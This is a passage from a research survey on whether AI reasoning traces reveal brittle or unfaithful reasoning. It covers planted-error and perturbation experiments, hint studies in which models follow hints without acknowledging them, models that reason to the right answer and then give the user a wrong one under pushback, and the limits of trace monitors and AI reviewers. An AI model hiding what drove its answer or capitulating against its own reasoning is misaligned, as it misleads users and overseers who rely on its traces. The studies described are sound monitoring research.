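The test could be run on 847 questions, of which the model had originally answered 31.6% correctly. When its new answer matched the program's prediction, the original answer was correct 60.6% of the time, compared with about 20% when it didn't match. Wrong answers were often hard to detect from the traces alone. About two-thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation, and a detector that examined only the text flagged 12% of solutions with a wrong plan, compared with 18% of correct solutions.

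However, the prediction also failed for 45.5% of the correct solutions. In these cases, the model had solved the problem and written down its method, but when one number changed, it gave a different answer from the one that method produced. Some of these failures may be arithmetic errors, since the model was LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. They add to the evidence from ConceptARC that the method a model states in one run poorly predicts what it will do in the next. Hegde groups the traces by whether the original answer was right, so the results don't show whether correct answers with flawed traces are more fragile than correct answers with sound ones.

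Other recent work measures both reasoning and robustness but does not link them run by run. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) scores scientific agents on accuracy and on the validity of their reasoning, with and without disturbances during a long task. Agents often continued the task while their reasoning deteriorated, and some of the more accurate ones lost the most. These results are averages for whole models, so they don't show which of an agent's original successes a reviewer should have doubted. Puduppully and colleagues checked individual traces but did not change the numbers in the problems that the model had solved with faulty steps.

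Romanou and colleagues may already have the data for a first test of whether low-graded traces predict later failures. They graded Claude's traces on the original questions and know which of those questions it got wrong after the changes. Among the questions Claude first answered correctly, they could check whether it later failed more often on those with low grades. They would need to compare questions of similar difficulty, because a hard question can produce both a poor trace and a later failure. They would also need to repeat the original questions to see how many answers changed by chance. Typos would still be a weak test of shortcuts, and changing the fact or number that a flawed step relied on would be much better.

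The grader would also have to determine which flaws matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 237 traces, 24 of which reached the correct answer despite containing an error.

| Kind of error | Traces |
| --- | --- |
| In an abandoned line of thought, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| In a calculation, but too small or too remote to affect the conclusion | 7 |
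| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

A reviewer who flagged all 24 as brittle would have been wrong about most of them. In one of the last two, the model had to count the modes of vibration below a threshold. Its argument was faulty, but the count was right because both modes in doubt were below the threshold. With a different threshold, the same argument could have given the wrong count.

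Two traces in 237 are too few to estimate how common such cases are. If that rate were typical, a researcher would have to read about 12,000 traces to find 100 such cases. Romanou and colleagues' judge graded more than 120,000 traces, so grading 12,000 is feasible, provided that the judge can detect the flaws that matter.

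## Changing the reasoning midway to see whether the answer survives

A flawed step in a trace often has no effect on the answer. To find out whether a step matters, researchers can change the step instead of the question. They stop a model partway through its reasoning, edit what it has written so far, let it continue, and compare the new answer with the original. They might insert an error, paraphrase a step or add irrelevant text.

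In one school maths problem, Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times that number, and another friend then takes half the total. The solution is 14 × 3 = 42, then 42 + 14 = 56, then 56 / 2 = 28. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) changed the second step to 42 + 14 = 54 and had models finish the solution. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27, but a model can respond in other ways.

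| Outcome | What the model might write next | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected | 42 + 14 is 56, not 54, and half of 56 is 28 | 28 |
| Followed | Half of 54 is 27 | 27 |
| Ignored | Half of 56 is 28 (with no mention of 54) | 28 |

An answer of 27 shows that the planted number influenced the model, but an answer of 28 could mean either that the model caught the error or that it never relied on that step.

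### Long traces that mostly recovered

The largest of these experiments comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They made seven kinds of edit:

- Two were harmless: adding a correct step written by another model, and paraphrasing everything written so far.
- Two added noise: scattering random characters through the latest step, and replacing that step with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
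- Three were misleading: adding a wrong step, adding a false mathematical fact, and inserting the start of some reasoning about an unrelated topic.

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained to write long chains of thought. The 1,157 problems covered maths, science and logic, and every model had solved all of them before the edits. They made each edit at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the model's own trace. The model then continued the trace eight times, and they counted it as robust on that problem if at least five of the eight answers were right.

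Most of the models recovered nearly every time. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B was right 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% after five, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between one wrong step and the next. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

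This kind of recovery is different from robustness to new inputs, because a model could recover from every planted error and still rely on a shortcut.

Models often began to recover by expressing doubt. After a planted false fact, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. In unedited traces, a classifier labelled about 15% of sentences as expressing doubt about the earlier reasoning. This share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

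Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten text expressed doubt less often, in about 7% of sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style. Several models' traces became about 60% shorter, and paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. In support of this, adding the word "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised robustness on the logic problems by about three percentage points.

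But the comparison isn't quite fair to paraphrasing, which replaced all the text up to that point, while the other edits changed only one step. GPT-5.1 also judged that 7% of the maths paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones were not equivalent to the originals, so some of the lost accuracy may come from lost content rather than the change in style.

Recovery can also make the reasoning much longer. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by more than 200% on average, although two models account for much of that increase and the median was 158%. A wrong step added only 9% to 32% for eight of the nine models. The exception, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct step from another model, so the error itself can't explain the extra text.

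### Short solutions that often did not

Aravindan and Kejriwal got much worse results from small models. They gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to GSM8K problems, with the steps changed in one of five ways, and used 100 problems for each kind of change. Planted arithmetic errors worsened the results the most.

| Model | Accuracy after correct steps | Accuracy after a planted arithmetic error |
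| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The two smallest models lost 58 and 56 percentage points, and the average loss across all 13 models was 18 points. Switching units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered scores by about 9 points on average, though some questions didn't specify which unit the answer should be in. Adding a false claim by "the problem author" lowered scores by about 3 points, leaving out steps by 2, and adding irrelevant steps by less than 1.

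A model can go wrong without copying the planted error. In a problem about doing 5 more squats each day, the added text included a claim that the author thought 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use that equation, but it reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase grew, and answered 60 instead of 45.

### Why the results differ

Training is part of the explanation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) used the same procedure to test two ordinary models and one trained for reasoning. It edited a step in solutions that had led to the right answer, then measured how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer. The problems came from GSM8K, the knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

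| Model | Errors followed, GSM8K | Errors followed, MMLU | Errors followed, BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (trained for reasoning) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The reasoning model followed far fewer errors on the two harder sets. Its exact rates cannot be compared with the others because Jia and Mu kept only its longer traces.

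Training can't explain everything, though. Llama 3.1 8B followed 12% of the planted errors on GSM8K in this study but lost 35 points on the same benchmark in *Fragile Thoughts*. Jia and Mu edited the model's own solutions and used only questions it had answered correctly. *Fragile Thoughts* gave the model solutions from the dataset to complete, which encourages it to accept the earlier steps. I suspect this difference explains much of the gap.

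In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often corrected an error that came from an outside source but missed the same error in their own output. Adding "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3% across 14 open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). So the models could often correct the error once something prompted them to look for it, but a request to finish a solution does little to prompt that.

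The length of the trace probably matters too. The GSM8K solutions have only 3 to 10 steps, so a model may have one calculation left in which to detect the problem. A model in the middle of a long trace has many more steps left in which to check its work.

Scoring also explains some of the difference. If a model gets each continuation right 70% of the time, it will get at least five out of eight right about 81% of the time. At 90%, it will do so more than 99% of the time. But the results for repeated wrong steps on the logic problems are plain accuracy figures, and most of the models still scored above 90% after the first wrong step.

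### Mistakes that nobody planted

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where unedited reasoning goes wrong. They studied one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on problems from American maths competitions. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each step was valid, and people checked its judgements.

More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of the incorrect traces, only one step was invalid. The model usually then wrote many more steps that were consistent with the error and looked plausible individually. A reviewer who checked only whether each step followed from the one before could easily read most of the trace without noticing anything wrong.

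The errors look early partly because Zhu and colleagues measured position as a percentage of the trace's length. A mistake at step 10 is 50% of the way through a 20-step trace but only 10% of the way through a 100-step trace. Incorrect traces were much longer than correct ones, which makes their errors appear closer to the start. Still, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in 1,794 runs by coding agents, where the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

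The model's uncertainty about its next token also rose sharply where the reasoning went wrong. Zhu and colleagues measured this with entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum covers all of them. With logarithms to base 2, two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 1, while one at 99% and another at 1% give about 0.08. A reviewer needs the model's probabilities to see this signal, because the text may not reveal it.

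Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) had four small open models state their confidence after every step. At their first error, their average stated confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Theron then edited the stated confidence. Setting it to 10% rather than 95% at the faulty step raised the rate of correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points, depending on the model. But the same edit after a correct step led models to abandon sound reasoning and lowered their success rate by up to 22.8 points.

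Some of these failures were avoidable. Zhu and colleagues restarted failed runs from the last valid step, and in more than 20% of them at least one new continuation reached the right answer. But starting the problem again might have worked as well. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from partial traces with starting afresh, using the same total amount of text. Only 1 of 178 comparisons showed the partial trace providing something that a fresh start could not.

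### Losing a correct answer

A model can also reach the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one. Researchers find out what a model would answer partway through by cutting its reasoning short and prompting for an immediate answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes repeating this after every step to record how the answer changes.

When researchers tracked Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, in this way on 1,198 difficult multiple-choice questions, it held the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one on 179 of them (14.9%). The "fragile correctness" hypothesis is that the model sometimes enters a state in which it favours the right answer, but further reasoning can easily move it out of that state.

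Guessing could produce the same pattern. If a model guessed afresh among four options at each of nine checkpoints, it would hit the right answer at least once about 92% of the time. When the researchers reran the questions on which Gemma had lost the right answer, it lost the answer again in 46.8% of cases, far more often than on other questions. In about a quarter of the cases, Gemma had given the right answer a probability above 90% before losing it, which is hard to attribute to random guessing. But these questions may simply be hard for the model. Restarting from the point where it held the right answer would test that point more directly, although a lucky guess might not survive a restart either.

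Some runs that end in correct answers could have the same instability, if the model happened to stop before it changed its answer. Such a run would count as a success in the score, and its written reasoning might look entirely normal.

The researchers tried to predict these losses with linear probes. As a network processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers:

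score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Each *h* is an activation, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the score is above zero, the probe predicts "yes", which here means the model is about to lose the right answer. For example, with three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 (real probes use thousands), weights of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, and a constant of −0.5, the score is 0.3, so the probe predicts "yes".

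The probes were not very useful. Stopping the model when a probe predicted that it would lose the right answer raised accuracy by at most 5.2%, even on questions where it had previously done so. Only 8% of the training examples came from moments before such a loss, so the probes had few such examples to learn from.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. Jia and Mu trained a linear probe that predicted with 79% accuracy whether Gemma 2 would ignore a planted error, compared with about 67% for always guessing the more common outcome. They used another probe to find the pattern of activations associated with following errors. Strengthening or weakening this pattern did not change whether the model followed errors. A version with eight patterns changed the outcome in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed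 the error.

### Did the model correct the error or ignore it?

A model that survives a planted error may have corrected it, or its answer may not have depended on the edited text. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu classified 94.5% of Gemma 2's responses as ignoring the error and only 1.6% as correcting it. But this classification depends heavily on the instructions given to the LLM judge. Across all three benchmarks, the share of surviving answers judged to have ignored the error ranged from 4% to 89% under four versions of those instructions. People found the distinction easier, and two annotators agreed on 97% of 500 cases.

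Even a perfect label would cover only what the model wrote, and a model might notice an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that this happens often. In one example, a GSM8K problem about duck eggs, they planted the error 3 + 4 = 6 in the count of eggs the woman doesn't sell. The model's reasoning carried the error forward to get 10 eggs and $20, but its final answer was $18, which uses the correct sum.

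Three models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 still reached the correct answer on 55% to 77% of the GSM8K problems after their reasoning was changed midway. Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. The models also recovered on newly written problems, so they had not just memorised the answers.

The models might instead have solved the problem again while writing the final answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues removed the question and left only the faulty reasoning. The largest model's recovery rate fell only from 74% to 67%. But in the duck example, the reasoning still contained the 3 and the 4, so the model could redo the sum without relying on the planted result. When they ended the reasoning immediately after the planted error, the model recovered 80% of the time, so it could evidently solve many of these problems without further reasoning before the answer.

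Changing the activations gave better evidence that an internal process affects recovery. Phan and colleagues found an activation pattern that distinguished recovered runs from normal ones. Strengthening it raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. These results don't show whether the model repairs the faulty text or works around it.

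These models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. The reported figures imply that when their unedited reasoning ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right at most 11% of the time. A model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems that are hard for it, while planted mistakes also occur on easy ones, so the two recovery rates are not directly comparable. A high recovery rate after planted mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a model will recover from its own.

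To tell whether a model corrected a planted error or ignored the text containing it, a researcher could test whether the model needs the earlier reasoning. The researcher would delete that reasoning and let the model start again, with only as much room to write as it had after the error.

| Success without the earlier reasoning | Success after a planted error | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
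| High | High | The model can do without the earlier text, so survival says little about correction |
| Low | High | The model used the earlier text and repaired the error |
| Low | Low | The model needed the earlier text and couldn't repair it |
| High | Low | The model could do without the earlier text, but the error misled it |

The comparison needs several runs per question, because one success could be luck. The model must also do well with the original text intact, or a low score might only mean that the problem is too hard. If the model explicitly corrects the inserted error, the researcher can delete the correction and let the model continue from there. If the model then follows the error, its recovery probably depended on the correction.

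Easy problems like the one about buttons don't suit this test, because a capable model can solve them without the earlier steps. The iGSM problems with 23 operations would be better, because small models were close to guessing on them without a reasoning trace. A model that still solved those despite a planted error would probably have corrected the error.

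## Traces that leave out what moved the answer

The main objection to trace review is that a trace can present a sound argument but omit what determined the answer. A reviewer who checks every step will find nothing wrong, like a teacher marking correct working from a pupil who copied the answer from a neighbour. Planting errors in the reasoning tests whether the answer depends on the written steps. To test whether something outside those steps influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint in the question.

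### The hint experiment

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask again with a hint that points to C. If the model switches to C, they infer that the hint changed its answer and check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. If the trace contains only an ordinary-looking argument for C, they count it as unfaithful.

The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts its finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. This result is especially relevant to brittle reasoning because a habit learned in training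 is likely to recur on other inputs.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the grading was more lenient.

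The grading method matters a great deal. Young used two. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a keyword search accepted any trace that mentioned the hint in recognisable words, and a panel of three LLM judges decided the remaining cases.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
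| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor suggests that the models usually mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own conclusion. A reviewer would have found a clue in nearly every trace, but often no statement that the professor had influenced the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness rates like these are not an objective property of a model.

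A reviewer who sees only the final reply is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Correct answers that needed the hint

Anthropic had reported that its newer models hardly used such hints, which made the test uninformative. In 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reran it on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most other models and rarely acknowledged them. However, the judge could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have left out acknowledgements that were in the original.

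Redwood Research also tried hints that pointed to the correct answer. These cases matter most for brittle reasoning because the score hides the failure, whereas it already records the wrong answer that a wrong hint produces. With a correct hint, the model answers correctly and perhaps argues convincingly, although it got the same question wrong without the hint. The experiment exposes this failure by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint.

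The traces were least informative when the hint was correct. All 30 models acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, by a median of about 34 percentage points. Part of this gap exists because models sometimes solve a question on a second attempt without help. When Redwood Research excluded questions that a model solved at least once in five unaided attempts, the median gap fell to 19 points. There were also few usable questions, because strong models got few of the original questions wrong.

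These cases can be hard to judge. DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about a contract with a full legal argument for B, and added that the question's metadata confirmed B. Claude 3 Opus judged that R1 had acknowledged relying on the hint in the metadata. Claude Opus 4.8 disagreed, on the grounds that the legal argument would have led to B anyway. But R1 had chosen a different answer when first asked without the hint, so its legal reasoning alone had not led to B that time.

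### Mentioning something is not the same as relying on it

*Towards Agentic Failure Analysis* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, added biasing content to GSM8K problems and recorded separately whether the content made a previously correct answer wrong and whether the trace mentioned it.

| Model | Misled by the added content | Traces that mention the added content |
| --- | --- | --- |
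| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2% | 75.0% |

Claude and GPT-4o were misled about equally often, but Claude mentioned the added content in its traces almost six times as often. A reviewer who had only the traces might therefore conclude that Claude was much easier to mislead. Flagging every mention would also raise a false alarm nearly every time, because Claude might mention the content only to reject it. Traces that omit the content are equally hard to interpret. GPT-4o left it out of 87% of its traces, but in most of those cases the content hadn't misled it.

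These were single questions, and both models are old. An agent gathers most of its information through tools, where an influence can be harder to spot. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on questions with two defensible sides, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's leanings appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. They were either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails.

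All 15 models were less likely to record choosing an answer to suit the user when the cue to the user's preference came from a tool rather than the user's message. They were also less likely to do so when they had to infer the preference. The share of answers that matched the preference without such a record was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them, but for four of those seven, this was mainly because their traces disclosed less about cues in the user's message.

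Some answers that seem to follow an unmentioned cue may match it by coincidence. Gema and colleagues counted only answers that took a stance on questions where the model had been noncommittal without the cue. But with two sides to choose from, a model that took a side for reasons unrelated to the cue could still match the user's preference about half the time. The overall match rates were 43% to 58%. If cues from tools influenced models less, more of the matches with those cues would be accidental, and the traces would have had no influence to record.

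The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers from the largest model in each of eight families. With the full transcript, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time. Most of that performance came from the context and the final answer. Adding the reasoning helped by at most two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

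### Right reasoning and a wrong answer

A model can also reach the correct answer in its reasoning and then give a different one. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer in eight further rounds. The challenges included doubt, appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers, but no new evidence.

In one case, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. The user asked, "Are you sure?" The model worked through the options again, concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, and then told the user it was D.

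Li and colleagues sort each round by whether the reasoning and the final answer are correct.

| | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning reaches the correct answer | The model holds its position | "Unfaithful capitulation" |
| Reasoning reaches a wrong answer | The answer is right despite the reasoning | Both are wrong |

They then measured how often the reasoning was still right in the first round where a correct answer turned wrong. They tested Qwen3-32B with its separate thinking text switched on and off.

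| Questions | Thinking | Correct answers that later turned wrong | Reasoning still right at that point | Number of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% | 67 |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 179 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, up to ten options) | On | 17.5% | 50.0% | 40 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 82 |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 32.0% | 25 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between the trace and the answer, but the figures also support a more favourable reading. On the general-knowledge questions, switching thinking on raised unfaithful capitulations only from about 4% to 6% of the initially correct answers. It cut failures in which the reasoning also failed to hold up from about 26% to 6%. Unfaithful capitulations make up half of the remaining failures mainly because thinking prevented so many of the others.

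Evidence from other models is limited. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had rates of 85.7% and 52.9% on the two multiple-choice sets, but from only 14 and 17 cases. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its reasoning as part of the reply, had rates of about 20%, from 21 and 9 cases. The labels look fairly sound. GPT-4o read 100 of the traces labelled as unfaithful capitulation, extracted the same conclusion from 86, and found no clear conclusion in 13.

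A reviewer who read only the reasoning would approve all of these runs. Comparing the reasoning's conclusion with the final answer exposes the problem, even if the reviewer doesn't know which is correct. The comparison is less useful for repairing answers automatically. When the researchers had the model rewrite its answer to match the reasoning, the rewrite corrected 13% of the general-knowledge cases where they applied it and damaged 56%. By then the reasoning often contained the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right answer.

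If a model's reasoning is sound, pushback from the user shouldn't change its answer, so these failures are a form of brittleness. But the mismatch appears only after the pushback. The model's first answer was correct, and its first trace could look sound.

### Detectors that are brittle themselves

Software might detect unfaithful traces that people can't. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors of unfaithful reasoning still work when the traces change. They produced 14,996 traces under ten kinds of change, starting from 750 problems in mathematics, common sense and general reasoning.

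Seven of the ten kinds of change, including paraphrasing the trace, reordering its steps and translating it, were meant to preserve its faithfulness, so a good detector should give the same verdict before and after. The other three, such as planting a cue that the trace doesn't mention, were meant to alter its faithfulness, so the verdict should change.

The table gives each detector's chance of ranking a random faithful trace above a random unfaithful one. Guessing would score 0.5. The first column of figures is for traces like those used to train the detector.

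| Detector | What it examines | Familiar traces | Traces from other models | Traces in another language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biasing features | Whether the trace mentions a cue | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Counterfactual | How the answer responds to edits in the trace | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hidden-state probe | The network's final activations | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Instance-level | A mix of behaviour and activations | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
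| Attribution consistency | How steady the network's attention is between steps | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| SIFT | How activations change between layers and steps | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The detector that did best on familiar traces was among the worst on Turkish ones. A developer who chose it by its test score would have made the same mistake as one who trusts an agent's score without retesting the agent on changed inputs.

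Paraphrasing alone changed the verdicts of the five older detectors on 29% to 36% of traces. SIFT, which Mohammad and colleagues designed to be more stable, changed its verdict on 8%, but it gave no verdict on 51%. When it was required to give a verdict on every trace, it got 32% of them wrong. Combining several copies of an older detector gave nearly the same overall result as SIFT.

Mohammad and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the instability to chance differences between training runs of the same detector. Their breakdown supports this for only one detector, attribution consistency, where chance accounts for 82%. For the other five, chance accounts for about 30% or less, and the changes to the traces account for the rest. Their scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3 are also hard to interpret, because SIFT uses a network's activations, which the developers of those models don't release.

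Any detector that relies on experiments, such as editing the trace or adding hints, also can't tell a faithful model from an unfaithful one if both respond identically to every experiment. More data from the same experiments wouldn't help.

### Incomplete but still informative

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a hint doesn't always make a trace unfaithful. A network performs many calculations in parallel, and a short written account has to leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that a model may omit a hint because mentioning it wouldn't help with the task, and argues that such traces are often more than after-the-fact rationalisations.

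This is a fair objection to calling the traces deceptive, but it is less useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether an answer is brittle. If the omitted hint made the answer correct, the reviewer needed to know about it, even if it was reasonable to leave it out.

A stronger reply is that models can't leave out reasoning they need to write down to reach the answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) took maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial to use, but others took work, such as a note giving the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

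METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't have used the clue without writing out some steps. Only three of the traces plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue. The models often didn't acknowledge using the clue, but their traces still showed the steps.

Next, METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the trace had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues, probably because a model that can't solve a problem has trouble writing a convincing solution to it. Writing a convincing solution is much easier for multiple-choice questions, since there is often a plausible argument for more than one option.

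Even a detector this accurate would raise many false alarms if clue use were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue. The detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 runs that didn't use one, so only about one flag in five would be correct. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made the models more open about using them.

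Dhoot (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. Given a simple hint toward a wrong answer, every model picked that answer and left the hint unmentioned more often than it would have picked the answer by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the model had to calculate what the hint meant, the excess was at most 5 points. But the models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out or didn't try, so this result doesn't prove that they would have written out the calculation if they had used those hints.

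How hard a hint is to decode also depends on the model. Most of the models needed written steps to decode hints based on multiplying large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they will be able to use more complicated shortcuts without writing anything down. Dhoot found that the tested models usually wrote out their working even when they didn't need to, with concealment below 30% for every combination of model and type of hint. That is encouraging, but training could remove this habit when a model doesn't need it to decode the hint.

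### What a reader can still catch

Reviewers have the best chance of detecting brittle reasoning in long tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. If the steps contain a calculation that works only for particular numbers, as in the iGSM problems, a careful reader can find it and work out which numbers would break it. If a difficult answer appears with no derivation, the reader can suspect that it came from memory or a leak. The tool calls still show when an agent skipped a check, as the refund agent did.

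A simple cue that tips the choice between plausible options is much harder to catch. An agent comparing two suppliers might favour whichever the search tool lists first, then write a sensible case for it based on price and delivery times. Every statement in the trace could be true, so to notice the effect of the order, a reviewer would have to reverse the results and run the agent again.

Comparing traces can also reveal what a single trace omits. Arcuschin and colleagues did this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* and found models arguing both that X is bigger than Y and that Y is bigger than X, with no planted hint. In the supplier example, if the agent praises a different supplier when the suppliers' order changes, comparing the two traces would expose the shortcut, even if neither mentions the order.

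## AI reviewers tested on finding faults in traces

For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), engineers marked the errors in agents' traces and researchers checked the marks, which took about two hours per trace. At that pace, a company whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day would need more than 200 people to read every trace. AgentPex, an automatic reviewer developed at Microsoft Research, takes 139 seconds and costs about two cents per trace, according to *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026).

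Most automatic reviewers are LLM judges. A good one finds the faulty steps, names the faults and doesn't flag sound steps. Suppose a trace has 20 steps, 5 of them faulty, and the reviewer flags 8 steps, 4 of which are faulty. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 50%. Its recall, the share of the faulty steps that it finds, is 80%. Flagging all 20 steps would raise recall to 100% but cut precision to 25%. Real reviewers can score lower than the one in this example. Claude Sonnet 4 had a precision of 40.5% and a recall of 54.9% when used with *CodeTracer* (2026), a tool that organises a coding agent's trace before a model searches it for faults.

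Recall alone doesn't show whether a reviewer can tell faulty runs from clean ones. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, every faulty run has a matching clean run. One small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones. A larger model saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind. It couldn't have detected those faults from what it saw, and it flagged the matching clean runs just as often.

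When given every step and told to check each one, the larger model caught all of those faults and flagged none of the clean runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model flagged one of these promises every time it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases.

A reviewer that raises no false alarms on 100 clean runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the runs it flagged would be faulty. Both models are small and old, and planted faults may be easier to spot than an agent's own.

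### Labelling every step

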